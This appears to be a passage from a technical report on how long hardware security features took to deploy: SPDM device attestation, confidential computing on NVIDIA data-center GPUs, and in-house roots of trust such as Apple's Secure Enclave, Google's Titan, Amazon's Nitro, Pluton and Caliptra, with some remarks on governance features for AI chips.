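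The controller and the card can agree on a key over a wire that an attacker can read. In an example with small numbers, both know the numbers 5 and 23. The controller secretly picks 7, divides 5<sup>7</sup> by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The card secretly picks 3, divides 5<sup>3</sup> by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The controller then divides 10<sup>7</sup> by 23, and the card divides 17<sup>3</sup> by 23. Both get the remainder 14, which never crossed the wire. Real keys use numbers far too large for an attacker to work backward to the secret ones. The card also signs the exchange, so an attacker cannot substitute their own numbers.

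### From USB Authentication to ISO/IEC 25706

DMTF wrote down its security requirements in September 2018. It took some of SPDM's content from USB Authentication, an existing standard for checking chargers and other USB devices. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019) reported a public draft in May 2019. Firmware Security's *DMTF releases SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) 0.95 spec* (2019) noted a newer draft that September. By then, DMTF had announced plans to add session keys in version 1.1.

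DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019), version 1.0.0, is dated December 22, 2019, 15 months after the requirements. Its contributors came from 11 companies, including Intel, AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). DMTF left secure sessions out of version 1.0, which probably got it out sooner, but any feature that needed a session had to wait for version 1.1.

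DMTF dates version 1.2 to December 2021, version 1.3 to June 2023 and version 1.4 to May 2025. Version 1.4 added support for signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Minor versions remain compatible with earlier ones, so a new controller can still check an old card. The old card gains the new functions only if its maker can supply them in a firmware update.

ISO and IEC published SPDM as ISO/IEC 25706, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, in February 2026, just over six years after version 1.0. It contains version 1.3.1, from July 2024, so it lacks the quantum-resistant signatures. DMTF expects the ISO/IEC standard to speed up adoption worldwide. As with TPM 1.2, manufacturers had been building products for years before international standardization.

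### Standards built on SPDM

SPDM defines the messages, while other standards specify how they travel and what a device does after the check. PCI Express (PCIe) is the main connection between a server's processor and its expansion cards. Compute Express Link (CXL) is a related connection for memory and accelerators. The Open Compute Project (OCP) is a group of data-center operators and suppliers that share hardware designs.

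| Standard | What it adds | Published | Mainline Linux in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe component measurement and authentication (CMA) | Carries SPDM messages over PCIe | 2020 | Under review |
| PCIe integrity and data encryption (IDE) | Encrypts PCIe traffic with keys set up through an SPDM session | 2020 | AMD support since February; Intel support under review in March |
| CXL 2.0 | Applies authentication and encryption to CXL devices | November 2020 | Depends on the unfinished CMA code |
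| OCP attestation requirements | Tell suppliers how components should report their identity and firmware | November 2020 | Not an operating-system feature |
| PCIe trusted device assignment (TDISP) | Lets a confidential virtual machine check a device and give it access to protected memory | 2022 | Basic framework since February |
| SPDM-to-storage binding | Carries SPDM messages over storage protocols | May 2025 | Not in the patches under review |

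TDISP has the most dependencies. When the hospital's confidential virtual machine needs an accelerator, the server's security firmware opens an SPDM session with the device and turns on link encryption. The device then locks its configuration so that the host cannot change it after the check. The hospital's checking program requests the device's certificates and measurements, using a new random number, and compares them with approved values. If they match, the virtual machine accepts the device and lets it use protected memory.

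This works only if the processor and the accelerator both have the necessary circuits and firmware, the host and guest operating systems support the procedure, and somebody supplies the approved values. PCIe's standards body published TDISP in 2022, but Linux did not include even a basic framework for it until more than three years later. Until then, a company that bought a capable accelerator could not use this protection with mainline Linux.

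### The values to compare against

The approved values, called reference measurements, usually have to come from the manufacturer, as with the TPM. NVIDIA (2023) supplies them for its network devices in CoRIM, a standard format for files that the manufacturer can sign. A checking program can read these files automatically, which solves part of the problem that held back TPM attestation on servers.

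SPDM lets each manufacturer decide what to measure, so a matching hash can mean different things on different devices. One manufacturer may measure permanent code, updatable firmware and settings, while another may leave out the settings. The operator needs to know what each measurement covers before relying on it.

### Products that support SPDM

In January 2022, DMTF published statements of support from server and component makers. Cisco said it had implemented SPDM in its UCS server line, which puts the first shipment at most about 25 months after version 1.0. HPE was still looking forward to supporting it in "upcoming servers", where the management controller would check expansion cards. Broadcom planned to use it in storage products, PCIe switches and network adapters. No company named a particular model, and only Intel named a version of SPDM, so the statements are weak evidence of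 what customers could buy.

NVIDIA's documentation is more specific. By September 2023 it listed SPDM 1.1 attestation for the ConnectX-7 network adapter and for BlueField-3, a network card with its own general-purpose processor. That was at most 45 months after version 1.0. DMTF had released version 1.3 by then, but NVIDIA's devices could still work with newer checkers that accepted version 1.1. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* later added ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and a chip that links GPUs to each other.

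### Linux and OpenBMC in 2026

Linux could carry SPDM messages well before it could check the responses. *SPDM & Device Attestation*, a slide deck from the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, lists support for management messages in Linux 5.15 and for a PCIe mailbox in Linux 6.0. The code for checking responses was then still a prototype.

Wunner (2023), in *[PATCH 01/12] X.509*, submitted Linux patches for PCIe device authentication in September 2023, and a second version followed in June 2024. Neither version reached mainline Linux. Francis (2026), in *[PATCH 00/18] lib*, proposed a replacement in May 2026, written in the programming language Rust. SPDM 1.3 runs to almost 250 pages, and a malicious device could exploit mistakes in the code that reads its messages. Rust prevents many common mistakes of this kind.

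Francis left out much of the standard to get a small first version accepted. The May patches can mark a device as authenticated, but they do not pass its certificates to other programs or let those programs supply their own random number, both of which an outside checker needs. *Rust SPDM in the Kernel* (Francis, 2026), the abstract of a talk for an October conference, still lists getting the code into mainline Linux among the next steps.

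Support for confidential virtual machines is further along, but less complete than it may appear. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) lists link encryption and secure device authentication as new features. Poirier (2025), in *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption*, had said the same code did not yet support device authentication. The developer Dan Williams, quoted in *Re* (Lukas, 2026), helps explain the difference. AMD's code was already in Linux but was "missing any facility for the host to attest the device". The server's firmware could set up a protected link, but the host could not obtain the evidence to judge the device for itself.

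Developers also had to decide who makes that judgment. A card may need a new check after a reset, but it may also be the card that connects the server to its outside checker. One proposal, discussed in Williams (2026), *Re*, is for the checker to approve a device once, and Linux would then only confirm that the same device had returned. Williams also warned that ordinary PCIe authentication offers less protection than TDISP, because it proves that the device's firmware answered but not that the memory addresses Linux uses to control the device still lead to that device.

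OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers, could support SPDM without the PCIe patches. It runs on Linux, which can already carry management messages, and a program on the controller could use libspdm, DMTF's open-source implementation, to run the exchange. But there appears to be no clear public record of whether the standard OpenBMC release included a complete SPDM checker in 2026. Server makers can add their own, so support has to be confirmed for each product.

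### What "supports SPDM" can mean

A device whose data sheet lists SPDM may still be unable to prove anything about itself. Version 1.0 requires a device to report the SPDM versions, capabilities and algorithms it supports, but makes certificates, challenges and measurements optional. A device may also report measurements without being able to sign them. A buyer therefore needs to know which optional functions the device has, not just which version it supports.

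SPDM then leaves the operator to check the evidence and decide how to respond when the measurements differ from the reference values, for example by refusing to load the device's driver.

A large operator may also want to issue its own certificates, so that its checkers can rely on one root key instead of a different one for each manufacturer. A draft from the Open Compute Project describes how to do this, and adds a message to SPDM because the certificate request in version 1.3 does not prove which device sent it. Several parts of the draft, including the instructions for installing the new certificate, are still marked "TODO".

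No one appears to have published a count of the devices that support SPDM or of the operators that check them. DMTF (2025) says that its specifications are in millions of products but that most people have "no idea" which ones. That total covers all of DMTF's standards, some of them decades old. The products and unfinished Linux code described above are indirect evidence that devices with SPDM became available well before routine checking did.

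The size of the installed base also depends on whether one counts components or whole servers. If each server had 12 components and 80 percent of all components supported SPDM, with support spread at random, only about 7 percent of servers (0.8<sup>12</sup>) would have it in every component. About 94 percent of components would need to support SPDM for half the servers to be fully covered. Companies often buy a server and its components together, so the real gap between the two counts is probably smaller, but a single old drive can still leave a server partly unchecked.

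### Dates for SPDM

July 2024 is the earliest plausible date by which half of the components in use could have supported SPDM. This assumes that every component sold from January 2022 supported it, that sales were steady and that components lasted five years. The true date is later, because several large manufacturers were still describing plans for SPDM in January 2022.

| Milestone | Date | Time from version 1.0 |
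|---|---|---|
| Specification date | December 2019 | Does not apply |
| First shipment | Probably by January 2022, in Cisco servers; by September 2023 in NVIDIA network devices, with version 1.1 | At most about 25 months for Cisco and 45 for NVIDIA |
| Default-on shipment | No firm date | Unknown |
| Half of the installed base | No count; for components, after July 2024 | More than 55 months |
| Active use | No firm date for data-center operators; mainline Linux support for ordinary PCIe devices was still unfinished in October 2026 | Unknown for operators; more than 81 months for mainline Linux |

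## Confidential computing on data-center GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects the hospital's patient records only while they are in the server's main processor and its memory. Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once and have their own memory. If the hospital wants a model to read its X-rays, it has to send them to a GPU, where the server's operator might be able to copy them. Confidential computing on GPUs extends this protection to the GPU.

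NVIDIA announced its H100 GPU and the chip's confidential computing feature in March 2022, and server makers began selling H100 systems that October. The production software for the feature came out 16 months later, and the first large cloud company made it generally available seven months after that. This is the closest precedent for a governance feature, because NVIDIA added a security function to an AI chip that customers were already buying for its speed.

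### From a research proposal to the A100

The idea was more than three years old by then. In October 2018, *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed a GPU that could run protected programs out of reach of the operating system and the driver software that controls the GPU. No GPU had the necessary hardware, so the researchers emulated the new functions on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. Programs ran with 17 to 33 percent overhead, mainly from encrypting data sent to and from the GPU. The researchers argued that chipmakers could add the hardware with little complexity and without changing the GPU's computing cores or memory controller.

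Two of the three researchers worked at Microsoft, which then developed a prototype with NVIDIA on the A100, the GPU that preceded the H100. NVIDIA called the feature Ampere Protected Memory. It reserved part of the GPU's memory for protected data and allowed only encrypted traffic in or out of that part. A small controller on the chip signed attestation reports and decrypted incoming data. Around March 2022, Microsoft invited customers to apply for a private preview of virtual machines with up to four A100s. At that point, Microsoft described the H100 generation as the next step because it would protect the integrity of data as well as its secrecy.

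Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a protected GPU environment in software to avoid waiting for new chips. They noted that many earlier proposals needed hardware changes that would take a long time to reach production.

### How the H100 protects a job

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100's fuses, which are tiny circuits that nobody can reset. This key and the code that checks the GPU's firmware form a root of trust on the chip itself. A post by NVIDIA from August 2023 describes what happens when a customer such as the hospital uses the GPU:

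1. The server's operator requests confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU's firmware erases its memory and sets up a hardware firewall against outside access.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the hospital's confidential virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with the GPU, and the two agree on a secret key.
4. The virtual machine collects the GPU's certificate and a signed report on its firmware and settings.
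5. If the report passes the check, the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready and sends it work.
6. When the job ends, the operator resets the GPU, and the firmware erases its memory again.

The records still have to move from the virtual machine's protected memory to the GPU's. The main processor does not let the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in an area of ordinary shared memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it internally. The operator can read the bounce buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. Both ends also count the messages, and the encryption depends on the count, so a message that an attacker records and resends will not decrypt.

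NVIDIA runs the main service that checks the reports, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. It compares each report with approved values that NVIDIA supplies. Customers can run the check themselves, for example on an isolated network, but their list of revoked certificates may then be out of date. Because NVIDIA supplies the approved values, GPU attestation avoids the lack of them that held back TPM attestation, but the hospital relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the approved values and usually the check itself.

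The approved measurement values also need to be maintained. NVIDIA reported in an advisory that it had repaired some H100-generation GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels. The repair changed the GPUs' measurements, so working GPUs could fail attestation with certain driver versions.

### What remains exposed

The H100 does not encrypt its memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA considers that memory safe from everyday physical attack tools. Published accounts disagree on whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that it does, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory as protected only by a firewall. Customers who fear an attacker with laboratory equipment cannot safely assume that Blackwell's memory is encrypted.

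*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from its threat model. The operator can always cut the power or refuse to run a job. The GPU's protection depends on the main processor, because the driver that holds the session key runs there. The attacks of October 2025 on Intel's and AMD's processors therefore put GPU jobs at risk even if the GPU has no flaw.

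Outsiders have trouble checking the design because NVIDIA keeps most of the code closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security study, had to reconstruct much of the design.

### Why the chip was not enough

H100 owners had the protective circuits from the start but could not use them. NVIDIA still had to write secure firmware, add encrypted paths to its driver and set up the attestation service. The rest of the server had to be ready as well:

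| Component | Early access, August 2023 | Production software, as listed in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | AMD Milan or Genoa; Intel Sapphire Rapids for selected customers | AMD Milan or Genoa; Intel Emerald Rapids |
| Linux kernel | A modified prerelease of version 5.19 | Modified versions of 5.19 for AMD and 6.2 for Intel |
| Hypervisor | KVM, with a development version of QEMU | KVM or Microsoft's Hyper-V |
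| NVIDIA driver | Version 535 | Version 550 or later |

AMD chips with SEV-SNP were already on sale, so the processors did not cause the wait. Linux support was a bigger obstacle. In April 2024, NVIDIA expected unmodified Linux 6.9 to support both the host and the guest, but its later release notes specify 6.11 or newer for AMD servers and still require a modified kernel on Intel ones.

Microsoft could move sooner because it had its own hypervisor. It announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with H100s on November 15, 2023, three months before the production software was released (Microsoft, *Preview*, 2023). General availability followed on September 24, 2024 (Hande, *General Availability*, 2024). Customers could rent machines with one H100 each, in two regions. Google took longer, and by September 2025 it was the only other cloud company with confidential H100s in production,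 according to *Confidential LLM Inference*.

The production software supported only one GPU per virtual machine and could not replace the encryption key without restarting the virtual machine, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2024). Debugging tools and graphics programs did not work.

### Larger models and newer chips

The one-GPU limit excluded the largest models. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 397 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 397 gigabytes. A standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least five H100s, before counting memory for users' requests. Microsoft recommended its H100 machines for small and medium-sized models.

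NVIDIA says it released a confidential-computing mode for eight GPUs on April 23, 2025, 30 months after the first H100 systems. The mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one customer, even if that customer needs only two. It leaves traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink. Yin and Wang tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. Two customers could use separate pairs at the same time, and the GPUs in a pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. But the operator's software controls how the NVLink switches route traffic, and customers cannot use attestation to verify that software or its routing tables.

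Single-GPU confidential mode on Blackwell's B200 reached production quality around August 2025, about eight months after Blackwell systems began shipping in volume. The same step took 16 months for the H100, so the existing software and attestation service probably saved time. *Confidential LLM Inference* found no cloud provider offering the closely related B100 in confidential mode in September 2025. Google announced a confidential Blackwell service in 2026.

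Blackwell also has hardware for TDISP, which would let the GPU access a confidential virtual machine's memory without bounce buffers. Any PCIe switch between the GPU and the main processor must also support the encrypted link. NVIDIA described TDISP as a future alternative in its August 2025 white paper, and Yin and Wang were still waiting for standard software to support it in May 2026.

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA announced confidential computing across a whole rack of its next generation, Rubin, with 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling the rack in the second half of the year. Vera relies on Arm's CCA, so early operators who want confidential virtual machines will probably depend on NVIDIA's modified kernel.

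### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's calculations, but it slows communication with the rest of the server. AI software sends the GPU many small commands, and the GPU now has to receive each one in encrypted form. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an extra 12 microseconds per command on a B200. One popular program for running models, vLLM, sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text:

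185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In one test with a small model and eight simultaneous requests, turning on confidential mode increased the time for a step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, or about 50 percent. The delay matters less when each step handles more requests. Software can also reduce the delay by recording a long series of commands once and having the GPU replay it. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

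How much confidential mode slows a GPU depends heavily on the software and the task. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertised up to 98 percent of normal performance. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI models in confidential mode, found that the mode lengthened delays between pieces of text on Blackwell by 1 percent to more than 100 percent.

| Measured by | GPUs | Task | Loss of throughput |
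|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, with tuned software | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Running Qwen3-8B with standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Running Qwen3.5-397B with tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Running Qwen3.6-27B at 128 simultaneous requests | 21%; 9% after changing one setting |
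| Tinfoil | Blackwell | Training | 18–32% |

All of these groups have a commercial interest in confidential computing, so the large performance losses they report are more convincing than the small ones. Faster chips can increase the relative performance loss because they shorten computation time but not communication delays. Yin and Wang found that, with the same software and workload, performance fell by about 10 percent on a slower Blackwell GPU and 26 percent on a B300.

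### Off unless the operator turns it on

Confidential mode is off by default. NVIDIA describes "CC-Off" as standard operation for the H100. Only whoever controls the server can change the mode, so a customer who rents an ordinary GPU virtual machine cannot turn it on from inside that machine.

Nobody appears to have published the share of GPUs that run in confidential mode. VentureBeat reports a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium in which 18 percent of organizations had confidential computing in production and 57 percent were piloting it. The survey counted organizations rather than chips and was not limited to GPUs.

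Operators have not given their reasons in any systematic survey either. Asad and Grunseid believe that most would choose speed over confidentiality if confidential computing halved their throughput. Other drawbacks are easier to document. Confidential mode disables the performance counters that engineers use to find bottlenecks. It can also make models slow to load, which would affect operators that move models between GPUs throughout the day. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with standard software, though their own loader cut this to about 8 seconds.

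Operators also bear these costs while customers get the protection, so operators have little reason to enable the mode until customers ask for it. AI developers are now asking because they want to run valuable models on other companies' servers without exposing them to theft. On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA introduced a version for them that protects a dedicated server without dividing it into virtual machines, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA also says its GPUs will help expand Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles some AI requests from Apple devices.

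### AMD and Google

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's system as the only one of its kind entering large-scale use. AMD processors with SEV-SNP provided the CPU side of the protection in Microsoft's first H100 service. But there appears to be no public date for general availability of an equivalent mode on AMD's own Instinct AI accelerators.

In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which uses Google's own AI chips (TPUs) in a protected environment to process personal data for features on users' phones. Google designed it for its own products, so it is not directly comparable with a mode that customers can rent or switch on in servers they own.

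### Dates for NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA has not published a specification complete enough for another company to build from, so the intervals below start at each announcement. The estimate of when half of the installed base had the hardware assumes that every NVIDIA data-center GPU sold from October 2022 had it, that sales were steady, and that GPUs lasted five years. Sales actually grew quickly, which would make the date earlier, but customers also kept buying older models, which would make it later.

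| Milestone | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026, for the rack-scale version |
| First shipment of the hardware | October 2022, after 7 months | Around the end of 2024, after about 9 months | Second half of 2026 |
| Early-access software | July 2023, after 16 months | No firm date | No firm date |
| Production software, one GPU | February 2024, after 23 months | About August 2025, after 17 months | No firm date |
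| General availability at a large cloud | September 2024, Microsoft, after 30 months | No firm date; Google announced a service in 2026 | No firm date |
| Default-on shipment | Never; the standard setting is off | No evidence of a change | No evidence of a change |
| Half of the installed base | About April 2025 for all NVIDIA data-center GPUs with the hardware, after 37 months, on the assumptions above | Included in the H100 estimate | Included in the H100 estimate |
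| Active use | No count; customers could rent it as a regular service from September 2024 | No count | No count |

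## Deployment by one company compared with deployment across an industry

NVIDIA leaves it to the owners of its H100s to turn on confidential mode, while Apple, Google and Amazon make that decision themselves for the security hardware they have built into their products and servers. Compared with an industry that first has to agree on a standard, these integrated companies saved most of their time after developing the hardware, because they could start using it as soon as they installed it. They did not always develop it faster. Amazon took about five years to complete its Nitro system, longer than IBM and Atmel took to develop the first standard TPM.

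### Apple's Secure Enclave

The Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside Apple's main chips that guards a device's encryption keys. It reached customers in the iPhone 5s in September 2013, ten days after Apple announced the phone. In newer iPhones it works with a storage chip that counts passcode guesses. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the storage chip raises the count before checking each guess and erases the protected data once the count exceeds a limit, such as ten. A thief who tries ten random guesses at a six-digit passcode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

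Apple designs the chip, the phone and the operating system, so it could deploy the Secure Enclave without a public specification. App developers ask the operating system to protect a key and don't use the Secure Enclave's internal commands. Owners had no firmware setting to turn on, because the phone uses the Secure Enclave whenever someone unlocks it.

The installed base then grew as people replaced their phones. If sales were steady, phones lasted four years, and every iPhone sold from September 2013 had a Secure Enclave, then half of the iPhones in use would have had one by September 2015. Rising sales would make that date earlier, while sales of the cheaper iPhone 5c, which lacked the feature, would make it later.

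Macs took much longer because they ran on Intel processors. Some MacBook Pros got a Secure Enclave in 2016 through an additional Apple chip, the T1, and other Macs followed from December 2017 with its successor, the T2. In November 2020, more than seven years after the iPhone 5s, Apple began moving Macs to its own processors. Every Mac model it has introduced since then has a Secure Enclave.

Apple also had to wait for new hardware when it improved the design. Its A11 chip, released in 2017, added protection against an attacker who restores old contents of the Secure Enclave's memory. Owners of earlier iPhones could get this protection only by buying a newer model.

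### Google's Titan

Google began shipping devices with other companies' root-of-trust chips in 2009. By 2014 it had concluded that it needed its own, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). The suppliers gave Google little or no access to their source code, so it could not fully judge how secure the chips were. Johnson and Rizzo also said in *Titan silicon root of trust for Google Cloud* (2018) that no existing product met Google's needs and that owning the design let it respond faster to new risks. Google presented its chip, Titan, in March 2017.

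Titan sits between a server's processor and the flash memory that holds its firmware. Savagaonkar and Porter (2017), in *Titan in depth*, describe how it keeps the rest of the server from starting until it has checked the firmware's signature. Google also ties each server's network credential to approved software:

1. Google's management system tells the server which software versions to run.
2. Titan creates a key that works only if the server has started those versions.
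3. Google issues a credential to the server and encrypts it with that key.
4. If the server starts anything else, it cannot decrypt the credential. Other servers then refuse to exchange data with it, and it receives no work until Google's systems repair it.

When Google fixes a flaw, it revokes the old credentials and issues new ones that only the corrected software can unlock, so a server that missed the update is no longer part of the fleet.

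Google does by itself what TPM attestation required several organizations to do. It records each Titan chip's identity in a private database at the factory, chooses the software and runs the checking system. But it has not published how many of its servers have Titan or when most of them had it. Google wrote in 2024 that the controls apply to "production machines that are equipped with Titan", which leaves open how many machines lacked it.

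### Amazon's Nitro

In the early years of Amazon's cloud, each server ran management software on the same processors as its customers' virtual machines. This software used up to 30 percent of a machine's resources, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020). Amazon's Nitro system moves this work to separate cards. A security chip on the main circuit board checks the server's firmware, and Amazon's staff can manage the server only through a restricted set of commands.

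Amazon began designing Nitro in 2012 and built it in steps. The first card handled networking in 2013, and storage followed in 2014 or early 2015. Amazon then bought Annapurna Labs, the chip company that had helped with storage. The complete system arrived in November 2017 with a type of virtual machine called C5. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has built every new virtual machine type on Nitro since the start of 2018.

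Customers rent virtual machines and never handle the Nitro cards, so Amazon did not have to publish how the cards work. It also had a commercial reason to hurry, because it could rent out the capacity that management software had been using. Half of Amazon's servers would have had Nitro by mid-2020, assuming that every server installed from January 2018 had the full system, installations were steady and servers lasted five years. The date may be later if Amazon kept adding servers for older instance types.

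### Android, Pluton and Caliptra

Google writes the Android operating system, but companies such as Qualcomm and MediaTek design most of the chips, and many others build the phones. Android 4.3 let apps keep keys in protected hardware in 2013, the same year Apple shipped its chip in the iPhone 5s, but only on phones whose makers had included that hardware. Android 7.0 added attestation in 2016, which let a bank check whether a customer's key was in hardware. From 2017, Google required attestation on phones that launched with Android 8.0 and Google's app store. App developers therefore waited about four years after Android 4.3 before they could expect attestation on new phones.

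Pluton is a security processor that Microsoft designed for chipmakers to build into a PC's main processor. It can serve as a TPM without the exposed wiring that connects a separate module. Microsoft used an earlier version in the Xbox One, a console it controlled, in 2013. It announced Pluton for PCs in November 2020, with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as partners, and the first PCs with Pluton came out in 2022.

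PC makers did not have to use Pluton. *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft's Pluton Processor by Default* reports that Lenovo shipped its 2022 ThinkPads with AMD chips with Pluton switched off. Lenovo's Intel models did not support Pluton at launch, and Dell chose not to use it, according to Windows Central's *Why Dell and Lenovo aren't using Microsoft Pluton for security*. Microsoft had more control over Copilot+ PCs, a class of computers for AI software that it introduced in 2024. All of them have Pluton on by default, according to an announcement reposted by TechPowerUp. The class began with Qualcomm chips and expanded to AMD and Intel chips in September 2024. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites Microsoft's figure that Copilot+ PCs made up 15 percent of premium PC sales in one holiday season. This does not measure Pluton's full reach,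 because other PCs can contain it too.

Caliptra is a root of trust that chip designers can build into processors, GPUs and storage controllers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in October 2022. They publish the circuit design and firmware as well as the specification, so a chip team can start from working code. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) lists the full block at about 1.64 million logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, excluding Caliptra's own memory. Its size is therefore unlikely to have delayed large chips.

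Agreement was harder because major technical decisions need three-quarters of the votes among the four founders, so any two can block a decision. The CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, acknowledges in its specification that it is "challenging to align partners". CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. In April 2024, Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon* (2024) reported that the first chips would reach the market in 2026. If they shipped in the second half of that year, they would arrive 29 to 34 months after version 1.0.

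There is still no clear public record of a product on sale with Caliptra inside. AMD has committed to using it in server chips, and its Venice generation is arriving from 2026 through 2027. But xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 "Venice" to 256 Cores* (2026) does not list Caliptra among Venice's features. AMD plans its next generation for 2028, so leaving Caliptra out of Venice would delay its arrival in AMD's server chips by about two years. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown*, a news summary, describes Caliptra 2.0 as standard in Microsoft's 2025 servers. This is hard to believe, because the design came out only in April 2025 and a new chip takes longer than the rest of that year to reach a data center. Microsoft may have been using an earlier version or describing its plans.

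### Counting from the first design work

Standards bodies announce a project years before anyone can buy the result, while integrated companies usually say nothing until launch. Measuring deployment time from the announcement therefore makes integrated companies look much faster than they are.

| Hardware | First known work | First product | Time from first work | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
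| Secure Enclave | Unknown | September 2013 | Unknown | 10 days |
| Titan | About 2014 | In a server by August 2017 | About 3 years | Unknown |
| Nitro | 2012 | First card 2013; full system November 2017 | About 1 year; about 5 years | None for the full system |
| First standard TPM | 1998 | May 2002 | About 4 years | 31 months, from the alliance's public announcement in October 1999 |
| Pluton in PCs | By 2013, for the Xbox One | 2022 | At least 9 years | Over a year |
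| Caliptra | By 2022 | Expected in 2026 | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| OpenTitan | 2018 | March 2026 | About 8 years | 76 months |

Single-company and industry-wide projects took similar amounts of time to go from first work to first product. Titan took about three years and the complete Nitro system took five, while the first TPM took four and Caliptra probably did too. These are only a few cases, and the hardware differs greatly in complexity. Failed single-company projects are also harder to find, because a company that abandons a secret chip need not tell anyone, whereas the press covered Microsoft's decision to set aside its protected environment for Windows. The single-company projects that outsiders can study are therefore probably the more successful ones.

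OpenTitan allows a closer comparison because Google had already built Titan, a chip for the same purpose. Google started OpenTitan, an open-source successor, with outside partners in 2018. OpenTitan's timeline puts the RTL freeze in June 2023, about five years later. Google expected the chip in Chromebooks in 2025, but its *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced the first ones in March 2026, with data centers to follow later that year. Google's private project had taken less than half as long. Part of the difference may be that the OpenTitan partners also developed open testing methods along with the chip. Google could also wait for OpenTitan because it already had Titan.

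The difference between single-company and industry-wide deployment is clearer after the first product ships. Apple and Google made their hardware part of unlocking a phone or joining a network, so it was in use immediately. Most early TPMs stayed off for years, and some of the first PCs with Pluton shipped with it disabled.

### What outsiders give up

Amazon first published a full account of Nitro's security design in 2022, according to AWS (2026). The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design at Amazon's request and published its report in May 2023 (Redford (2023), *Public Report*), five and a half years after the complete system went into service. OpenTitan's partners had an outside laboratory examine their chip before Google put it in servers. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the examination led to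 several improvements. An open design lets researchers begin a review without the maker's permission, though it does not guarantee that the review will be careful.

A private design also works only with its owner's systems. A bank that rents servers from both Google and Amazon cannot check them in the same way, because each company has its own hardware and its own records of which chips are genuine. Amazon added attestation for ordinary virtual machines only in 2025, 13 years after it began designing Nitro. Until then, customers using those machines largely had to trust Amazon's account of what its servers were running. Google had objected to the same lack of visibility when it bought security chips from other companies.

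### Where AI chips fit

NVIDIA could add a governance feature to its next design and write the firmware and driver without waiting for a standards committee. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) finds that chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the functions needed, though they would need much stronger protection against well-funded attackers who have physical possession of the chip. But NVIDIA sells its chips to others, so its position resembles Microsoft's with Pluton more than Apple's with the iPhone, unless it ships the feature switched on and prevents owners from turning it off.

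Google designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, and runs nearly all of them itself. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said Google already tracked the location of these chips for security. NVIDIA said publicly at the time that it could not track its products after sale. Google can install such a feature, turn it on and check the results without asking a customer, but it has less control over TPUs it places in someone else's data center. OpenAI will have only part of this control over its Jalapeño chips, because it plans to run them with data-center partners.

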